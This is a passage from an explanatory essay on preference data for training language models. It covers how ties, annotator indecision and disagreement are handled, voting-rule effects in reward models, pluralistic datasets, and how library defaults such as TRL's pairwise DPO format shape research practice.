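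Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they used two language models to label ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic HH. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553. Both numbers were too small to affect training on the whole dataset, so they trained on smaller sets with a higher share of ties. The tie model's advantage over DPO grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie. That comparison favored the tie model, because DPO had to learn from a winner in each pair even though the labeling model had marked the pair as a tie. In another experiment, they added no tie labels and corrected for the shrinkage in the loss. The resulting model won 55.8% of decided comparisons with ordinary DPO when Llama was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen was.

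None of these experiments used ties reported by people. They show that a tie model can use pairs that would hurt ordinary DPO, but not how well it would work when annotators click "tie" for four different reasons.

### Labeling both answers as bad

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, learns from single answers that someone has labeled true or false. To reject both answers to a prompt, a developer stores two records and labels each one false. If the two labels have equal weight, the loss for an answer with implicit score $s$ is

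$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(s - z) & \text{if the label is true} \\ 1 - \sigma(z - s) & \text{if the label is false} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a baseline that estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. The last row of the table of pushes assumes that $z$ is zero. Both scores go down, because each answer is compared with the baseline instead of with the other answer.

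These labels don't show which of two bad answers is less bad. An annotator could also report that, and the developer could store a preference pair alongside the two labels and train on both losses.

Old preference pairs are a poor source of such labels, since both answers in a pair can be good or both can be bad. Hugging Face therefore warns developers who split pairs with TRL to check first that every chosen answer is good and every rejected one is bad, for instance by using absolute ratings from a reward model.

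A weakness of that check is that no particular score marks the border between good and bad, because a reward model trained only on preference pairs learns differences between scores. Ratings of single answers, such as the overall scores in UltraFeedback, work better. If the chosen answer got 2 out of 10, the developer can label it false.

### Annotators who are torn

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate indifference from conflict. Leaving aside values that span many cases, their model works as follows. A person has several priorities, and priority $j$ has weight $\omega_j$. On a given question it favors the first option by $\delta_j$, which is negative if it favors the second. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

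$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0)$$

If the total $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose two travel plans differ only in where to have coffee, with evidence of 0.06 for one and 0.01 for the other. For the father who wants to ignore his doctor, respect for his wishes might count 0.40 towards helping him, and concern for his health 0.35 towards urging him to stay at home. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it would treat the two questions alike. With both thresholds at 0.25, Flanigan and Si's model classifies the coffee question as indifference because the total evidence is only 0.07. It classifies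 the doctor question as a conflict because the total is 0.75 and the difference is only 7% of that.

Like the tie models, this one can't represent rejecting both answers. If both are equally wrong about the lift, no priority favors either, so the result is indifference, just as when both are right.

People do seem to feel such conflicts, and many report them when they can. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people decided who should receive a donated kidney, and in 18 the participant showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. One participant, choosing between a parent who would live ten more years and a childless person who would live twenty, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si also cite two earlier sets of experiments. In those by McElfresh and colleagues (2021), participants making kidney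 decisions often chose "undecided" when they had that option. In those by Rosas and colleagues (2019), many people reported conflict over moral dilemmas. These are life-and-death choices, so indecision may be rarer when annotators compare ordinary chatbot answers.

### What forced answers cost in simulations

Flanigan and Si simulated people who weighed five priorities when choosing which of two candidates should receive something. A program selected the most informative question it could each time and estimated the person's weights from the answers. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of weights. In the first experiment, the simulated people had to answer even when they were indifferent or in conflict, and the researchers tested three ways they might do so. The program assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry answers throughout.

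The table shows how much the program lost when it used the learned weights to choose among five candidates. It gives the average loss as a percentage of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst loss as a percentage of the largest such difference.

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
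| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little damage on average but much more in the worst case. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. In 38 of the 40 runs, people who fell back on their most important priority when undecided made it look more important than it was. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that undecided people choose by coin flip, which had the lowest average loss here. Systematic habits are harder to correct for, because the training program would need data on what each person does when undecided.

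In the second experiment, people could say they were undecided, and the program used those answers. The table gives the total error in the five weights, which can be at most 2, after 100 questions, with both thresholds set to 0.4.

| Answers the program used | Error |
|---|---|
| Forced choices, with undecided people behaving exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes | 0.16 |
| Clear choices only, with reports of indecision discarded | 0.34 |
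| Clear choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 |

With reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still above that level after 100. The reports help because a clear choice shows only that one side outweighs the other by at least some margin, whereas a report of conflict puts both an upper and a lower bound on the difference.

Letting people distinguish indifference from conflict barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" option would have been enough here. A developer who needs to know that both answers were bad would need more than that. The advantage over ideal forced choices disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions.

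Real annotation would probably benefit less. The simulated people knew their preferences and reported them accurately, apart from some random noise, and the program was given the five features that mattered. Flanigan and Si also point out that reports of indecision may be less useful when questions aren't chosen for how informative they are, which is usually the case in preference datasets for language models.

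### The case for forcing a choice

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) argues that when the only aim is to find out which of two models people prefer, ties only dilute the evidence because they favor neither model. If people prefer one model in a share $0.5 + \delta$ of comparisons, detecting this reliably takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ clear judgments, or 731 for a 56–44 split. Close contests are fairly common. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 clear judgments had a split of 60–40 or closer.

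Whether a tie button wastes judgments depends on how annotators would choose without one. Suppose they find 40% of comparisons too close to call and split 56–44 on the rest.

| What annotators do with close calls | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| Choose, with the same 56–44 split | 731 |
| Report a tie, which the developer discards | 1,218 |
| Choose at random | 2,029 |

Forcing a choice works best when people have a slight preference they would not otherwise report, and worst when they have none. A developer could find out which is the case by offering a tie button and then asking everyone who presses it to choose anyway. An even split among those extra choices would mean they are noise.

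A reward model's task is harder than that of Lee's test because the model also has to learn how large each gap is. A tie is direct evidence that the gap is small. Forced choices can show this only if many people judge the same pair and split evenly, but most pairs get few judgments.

Annotators may also use a tie button to avoid the effort of choosing, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. A careless tie can do more damage than a random choice because it always pulls the gap toward zero, even when one answer is clearly better. Judges also differ in how readily they declare ties. Qwen declared four times as many as Llama in the same dataset.

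One remedy is to give each judge a separate value of $\nu$, so that a tie from someone who rarely reports one counts as stronger evidence that the answers are equally good. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) did this with the Davidson model when language models judged each other's values. For 20 historical characters played by the same model, the fitted values imply that two equally good answers would tie 37% to 45% of the time, depending on the character. The method requires a record of who made each judgment, which a preference pair doesn't include.

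## Disagreement between the people who judge

If ten annotators compare answers A and B and six choose A, the preference pairs record six wins for A and four for B, but not who made each judgment. Those counts could come from ten people who are each mildly unsure and pick A 60% of the time, or from six who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B.

Bradley-Terry training can't distinguish the groups. Pukdee and colleagues showed that training on such data learns the probability that one answer beats the other. That probability is 0.6 in both cases, so both have a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

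Later training can turn a modest 60–40 preference for answer A over answer B into a near-certainty. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and the penalty for drift is $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF policy favors A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time. This does little harm if the split arose because everyone was unsure, but if four in ten users firmly prefer B, almost all of them get the answer they rejected.

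A developer could distinguish people who choose the same response 60% of the time from people with firm preferences by asking everyone the same question twice. The first group would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, while the second would always repeat it. But this works only if the dataset shows which judgments came from the same person.

### How training counts the votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the annotator's identity as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. In their version, an answer's score is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every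 pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose ten annotators rank three routes for an afternoon in Rome from best to worst. Route A climbs many stairs to the best views, route B is step-free, and route C is a bus tour that is mostly spent in traffic. Six of the annotators walk easily, and they rank the routes A, B, C. The other four use wheelchairs, and they rank them B, C, A.

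| Route | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other routes, but B has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these win rates gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

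B may well be the best recommendation, since everyone can use it. But it wins only because the bus tour was in the data. If the annotators had compared just A and B, A would have won by 0.41, even though nobody's opinion of either route had changed.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six who walk easily pretended to prefer the bus tour to B, B's average would fall to 40%, the bus tour's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Paid annotators probably know too little about each other to do this, but an organized group rating a public chatbot might try it.

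With only two options, Borda count follows the majority, however much the minority cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose low-income students make up a fifth of users and each gains 10 points from the information, while everyone else loses 1 point from annoyance. Including it adds 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so training removes it.

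More data wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefits when the comparisons have hidden context. Training does get the order right in some cases, such as when individual differences act like the same random noise on every answer. The Pell Grant example is different because the people who disagree with the majority have much more at stake.

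### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly a training method can serve users who disagree. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model's answers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users in that case could have got twice as much utility on average.

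Gölz and colleagues model one prompt at a time and assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula. Someone who values two answers at $u_1$ and $u_2$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_1-u_2))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) They also assume that one person's utility of 0.5 means the same as another's.

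If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is about 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 2.5 when $\kappa$ is 5. At $\kappa = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

The proof relies on a population like this one, with $\kappa = 5$. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer wins about half of its comparisons with every other answer, so the data doesn't distinguish it from the others. But its average utility is 0.20, and that of every other answer is 0.08. Each minority user's preference is ten times as strong as a majority user's but shifts the win rate only about four times as far, because a probability can't rise above 1.

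RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. For large $\kappa$, their distortion is at least about $\kappa$, twice the limit, even when the model can drift any distance from the reference model. When drift is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. This can happen when the reward model has learned the scores of two answers mostly from comparisons with a third answer that the language model hardly ever writes. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, always stays within the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons.

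Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't always give a better answer. For the three routes in Rome, it would always recommend route A, the stairs, because A beats both of the others. The annotators in that example always choose the route they prefer, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose instead that they choose as Gölz and colleagues assume, with $\kappa$ at 5. The people who walk easily value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the wheelchair users value A at 0 and B at 1. Then A wins only 38% of its comparisons with B, because the people who walk easily often pick B by chance and the wheelchair users almost never pick A. The guarantee therefore depends on people being less consistent when they value two options almost equally, which seems roughly true but is hard to check when each person judges a pair only once.

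The result also suggests a use for annotator IDs. The same limit applies to RLHF and Nash learning even with two or more comparisons per person, but Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method might get past it by using the pattern in each person's choices. In the example with the special answer, a minority member who picks it once will almost always pick it again, which a method can detect only if the data links the two choices.

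### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement. About three of their 1,095 participants rated each of 1,761 answers. Across the five criteria, people who rated the same answer gave different ratings 85% of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity |
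|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest option | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. It also produced a larger training set, with 5,475 ratings instead of at most one per answer. The training set limited to unanimous answers was probably very small, since people agreed on only about 15% of answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, so the size of the training set probably doesn't explain most of the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting.

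A more likely cause is that a majority vote discards the minority's ratings. If two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority rating is "strongly disagree", while the average rounds to "disagree". The average still reflects the third person's rating, though not who gave it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes than for recording who gave each rating.

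The test was also narrow, since the models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and all the prompts concerned gender. Ali and colleagues measured whether the models became less toxic, but not whether people with different views were happier with them.

Participants' ratings differed between groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved slightly differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046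 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Since GPT-4o mini gave these scores, the differences may partly reflect which groups' standards are closest to its own.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity ratings, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A demographic label is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which person made a judgment.

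### Datasets that record who judged

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to several of 21 language models and rated the replies with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to the person's profile. Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because developers can convert them into rankings but can't recover scores from rankings.

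*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper compares it with PRISM and the older Anthropic HH dataset.

| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
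| Shows who judged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that annotators in Community Alignment mark only their favorite of four answers. Each choice becomes three preference pairs, with the favorite beating each of the other answers. Where ten people judged the same prompt, the pooled pairs can contain the same two answers in both orders. A reward model can learn from these pairs how evenly people split, but not whether the same people disagree with the majority from one prompt to the next.

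Converting PRISM's scores into pairs discards how far apart the scores were, so 90 and 85 become the same pair as 90 and 5. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs pooled across participants and correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people who weren't in the training data. *PEBS* then uses annotator IDs to adjust the model's scores for each person.

PRISM also shows why it matters who the annotators are. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one language model for everyone. When 100 White Americans chose, the average result for the whole US sample was at least as good as when a representative group of 100 chose, but the results were worse for people who weren't White. No model satisfied everyone, and even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four on offer.

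Knowing who judged doesn't help if all the answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, people's choices can't show this difference. They therefore asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted a particular set of values, and fine-tuned models on those choices. Models trained on choices among ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, beat the originals on those values only about as often as expected by chance. Models trained on choices among the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

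### Predicting a range of opinions

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, doesn't need annotator IDs. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simplest version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2}}\right)$$

where $w$ marks the chosen answer, $l$ the rejected one, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If the means differ by 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 71% of people will choose the first answer. If both are 3, it predicts 57%.

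A single 60–40 split still can't show whether people are unsure or divided, but the results for the three routes in Rome suggest that people are divided. Route A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, although B always beats C. A wide range of scores for A would explain this, because the people who love it choose it over either alternative and the people who can't use it never choose it.

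Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic HH, where some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, so the hidden context was the instruction rather than the person. They ran the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The "cautious" models in the table scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

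| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from avoiding answers that some annotators would probably have scored very low. Predicting a range of scores didn't help by itself. This approach suits jailbreaks, but a developer who used it everywhere would let any small group veto an answer, and the model might avoid every topic people disagree about.

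An ordinary reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher just 3.7% of the time, though it was useless for judging helpfulness. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed can train two reward models and combine them explicitly, so inferring hidden context is mainly useful when nobody recorded that context.

### One model for everyone

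A company that deploys a single model has to decide how that model behaves, even if its dataset records disagreement between raters. For example, if every user gets the same route through Rome, someone has to choose between the stairs and the step-free streets.

A company can choose a better policy for its users if it knows which annotators disagreed. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed that the best single policy for users of different types maximizes their average reward, and that finding it requires information about the annotators. They found that even a little information helps, and that full feedback from every type makes it possible to learn the best policy. But they also proved that no DPO-style loss can do this reliably without a great deal of data.

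Averaging scores is also a value judgment, because it counts a large gain for a few people as equal to a small gain for many. It also requires scores to be comparable between people, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider ratings are less comparable than rankings. Some disagreements shouldn't be averaged. If annotators disagree about whether the Colosseum has a lift, some of them are wrong, and the developer should find out which.

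A single model can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method for services that know something about their users, such as saved settings. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user makes one comparison. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

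Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, meaning that the group could have done 8% better with the best fixed mix for its members. Under Nash learning, the distortion averaged 1.28, or 28%. The method works best when the members of a group share a favorite, but Ali and colleagues' low agreement figures suggest that members of demographic groups often don't.

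Another approach is to model each annotator individually. The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few scoring functions that everyone shares, plus a separate set of weights for each person. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that existing models of individual annotators are more accurate for people whose opinions are popular, and that having more judgments from a person made no significant difference to accuracy. Personal models may therefore work least well for people with less popular opinions, whom pooled training already serves badly.

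## How a software default becomes a research norm

Researchers used preference pairs before the libraries that now require them existed. Lambert recounts that in some of the earliest work on learning from human feedback, people scored a program's actions one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks.

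Their records could hold more than today's preference pairs. Each contained two clips and two numbers, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, which added up to one. The loss for a record was

$$-\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1)$$

where $P$ came from the Bradley-Terry formula. The numbers were 1 and 0 for a clear choice, and one half each for a tie. Contractors could also report that they were unable to compare the clips, and Christiano and colleagues left those comparisons out. The same formula could handle a 6-to-4 split among ten annotators, with 0.6 and 0.4 as the numbers. The clips contained many actions and generally began in different situations, so a comparison could cover much more than the next move.

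*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data now known as Anthropic HH. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn and marked how strongly they preferred one. The researchers excluded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. This discarded the strength of each preference a year before DPO existed, so DPO trainers cannot have caused the loss.

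DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls no clearly influential model trained with it until that autumn. Then a few teams, including Zephyr's, found that it worked well with a lower learning rate. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL in two to four hours on 16 GPUs. They published the code, the model, the binarized UltraFeedback data and tutorials together.

Christiano's and Bai's teams each had to decide what to keep from a judgment. The libraries used a format that already existed, and the main thing they added was to spare later users that decision. Someone who downloads Zephyr's data and follows the tutorial may not notice that anyone made a choice.

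### TRL's reach and its rule for new methods

When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on March 31, 2026, it reported 3 million downloads a month. Two other popular training tools, Axolotl and Unsloth, run on TRL's trainers and have thousands of users between them. If Hugging Face renamed a setting in TRL, both could break immediately.

The release post also compares TRL with eight other libraries and services. The table shows part of that comparison.

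| Software | Downloads per month | Preference training | Custom environments for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | Yes |
| torchtune | 370,900 | DPO | No |
| Tinker | 363,300 | None ready-made | None ready-made |
| veRL | 101,600 | None | Yes |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | No |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | DPO | Yes |
| OAT | 218 | DPO and three other methods | No |
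| PRIME-RL | – | None | Partly |
| PipelineRL | – | None | Partly |

Five of the nine libraries have preference training, and all five offer DPO, as does Tinker's separate cookbook. KTO, which learns from labels on single answers, appears only in TRL and in LLaMA-Factory, which borrows TRL's version. A developer who wants to train on human judgments with one of these tools will therefore find DPO much more often than any alternative. But three of the libraries without preference training are built for reinforcement learning, so pairs are far from universal.

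Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a library, because automated systems install the same one repeatedly. LLaMA-Factory had fewer than 1% of TRL's downloads but almost four times as many stars on GitHub, where developers bookmark software they like.

TRL 1.0 divides its methods into a stable set and an experimental one. Hugging Face promises that only a new major version can break code that uses the stable methods, while experimental methods can change at any time. It decides which experimental methods to move to the stable set by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain.

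This rule could favor formats that people already use. Suppose a researcher invents a new loss for preference pairs. It can run on every existing dataset of pairs, and Hugging Face may only need to add one more option to the DPO trainer. Another researcher invents a method that needs a label on every turn of a conversation, which requires a new dataset type, a new trainer and data that hardly anyone has. This method starts with few users and takes a lot of work to maintain, so it stays experimental, and other people have less reason to publish data for it.

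So far, ORPO, which uses preference pairs, is still experimental, KTO is among the next candidates for promotion, and GRPO has reached the stable set without using pairs. The promotion rule probably slows down formats with few users, but it doesn't protect pairs from a popular competitor. Hugging Face also expects its assumptions to go out of date. It notes that reward models looked essential for PPO, became optional with DPO and then returned as programs that check answers. It therefore writes each trainer separately, even when that duplicates code, so that one method can change without disturbing the rest.

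### From the library to the next paper

Once a library expects pairs, people have a reason to publish data as pairs. By default, torchtune's loader for the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH downloads a processed copy in what PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* calls "a standardized format", with a chosen and a rejected column.

Some tools generate new data in the same pairwise format. In NVIDIA's pipeline for synthetic preferences, the model that judges two answers can return only A or B. The pipeline then writes preference pairs, which the training step described in NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/dpo* requires. The guide suggests making the two answers more different if the judge returns many ties, although the output format doesn't allow ties. NeMo RL, the training library, can also load ranked lists, but this pipeline writes only pairs.

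Researchers then build on the published data. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) followed Zephyr's setup and used its binarized dataset, explaining that the Zephyr team had converted UltraFeedback to suit DPO. Lambert thought UltraFeedback was arguably still the best dataset for open preference tuning a year after Zephyr. Lambert worked on both Zephyr and TRL, so he knows this history well but isn't a neutral observer.

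Recent papers reuse whole training recipes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ran published commands from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, on 378,301 ready-made preference pairs. Ai2 had built the pairs from its own model's answers, but the new study used them for every model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) takes fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as its three kinds of post-training and compares five ways of combining them. Its findings therefore can't show what values models would have learned from a different kind of feedback.

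The data used to test automatic judges can lose information too. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets its users declare a tie. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons from Arena, in which people tried out two websites built by AI agents and voted for one. The dataset includes everything the agents did to build the sites, but no ties, because the researchers removed them to improve quality. Even research on disagreement can lose information this way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to preserve the share of annotators on each side of a question, but it uses only datasets that contain pairs or convert reliably into them, and it drops the ties from one of those datasets.

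Most of these choices make sense individually. A study of how random seeds affect jailbreaks needs to hold the rest of the training constant, and an established recipe makes results easier to compare. But a researcher who keeps ties or annotators' reasons in the data has fewer earlier results to compare with, which is a disadvantage even if the new format is better.

Contracts for human data add a financial reason to stay with a familiar format. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The buyer has to train on the early batches quickly enough to correct the instructions for later ones. Lambert warns that data that doesn't fit the existing pipeline often goes stale and is wasted. A team with a working DPO pipeline therefore has a good reason to order preference pairs.

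### An audit of 94 papers

These examples show how the loop works, but not how common it is. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) come closest to a broad measurement in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four influential papers: those by Christiano's and Bai's teams, the InstructGPT paper and an earlier Anthropic paper on assistants. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, ranked them by citations and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper.

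Most of the papers (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. The annotators found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% didn't specify which group's values a model should follow.

The sample makes a high figure for preferences likely, because at least three of the four starting papers train models on human preferences and papers that cite them will often do the same. The 82% therefore describes one influential line of research, not all work on alignment. Papers that used rankings or ratings could also fall into this category, so the figure doesn't measure the use of pairwise data alone. The audit didn't examine software, so it can't show whether libraries caused the pattern.

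The annotators also disagreed much more on some questions than on others. The table gives the share of papers on which they chose the same answer, and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Are values preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 |
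| Are values individual or collective? | 60.8% | 0.03 |

Kappa can be low because nearly all the papers belong in one category, so 0.22 isn't as bad as it looks. Still, the annotators disagreed on about one paper in four when they looked for a definition of value, which makes the 79% less certain than the 82%. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is weaker still. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average 70%. Some of the gap may come from disagreements that they later resolved by discussion.

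### Would people have chosen pairs anyway?

Pairs have advantages that could explain their popularity without any influence from software. One is speed, since 700 of Christiano's comparisons, at four seconds each, take about 47 minutes. Lambert notes that open research groups couldn't afford the $100,000 to $1 million that human preference data can cost, so they had a strong reason to reuse what others had published.

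Researchers also discard information they already have, which cost doesn't explain. Bai's crowdworkers had already marked the strength of their preferences, and GPT-4 had produced 16 scores for each UltraFeedback prompt. Letting a model that judges answers return "tie" would also cost almost nothing.

Training on pairs can also take more memory than training on single answers. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pairs roughly doubled the memory needed per example, so the developers kept the pairs and halved the maximum length from 32,000 tokens to 16,000.

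Reliability is a better argument for pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare more easily than they could score, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning preferences. Even when choosing between two answers, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If people disagree this much about which answer is better, a researcher may reasonably doubt their judgments of how much better it is. Smart and colleagues considered using a scale with several points in their audit, but settled on two options plus "not applicable" because they worried that annotators would use the scale differently.

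Christiano's contractors could also decline to pick a winner in 2017. Concern about reliability is a reason to ask simple questions, but not to force annotators to pick a winner or to delete the record of who answered.

Pairs make the mathematics convenient, but neither Christiano's loss nor the derivation of DPO requires each record to have just one winner and one loser.

Cost and reliability probably explain most of why researchers started asking for comparisons. Software defaults better explain why people later discard existing rankings, ratings or ties to fit the data to a trainer. Zephyr's conversion of UltraFeedback is the clearest case. Bai's decision to ignore preference strength shows that people also discarded information without such a default.

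### What open models train on now

Recent model reports show that large developers can move away from preference pairs quite quickly. If they were locked in, they would find this hard even when another method worked better. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, as using about a million preference pairs, followed by a small stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. For DeepSeek R1, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became a central stage of training.

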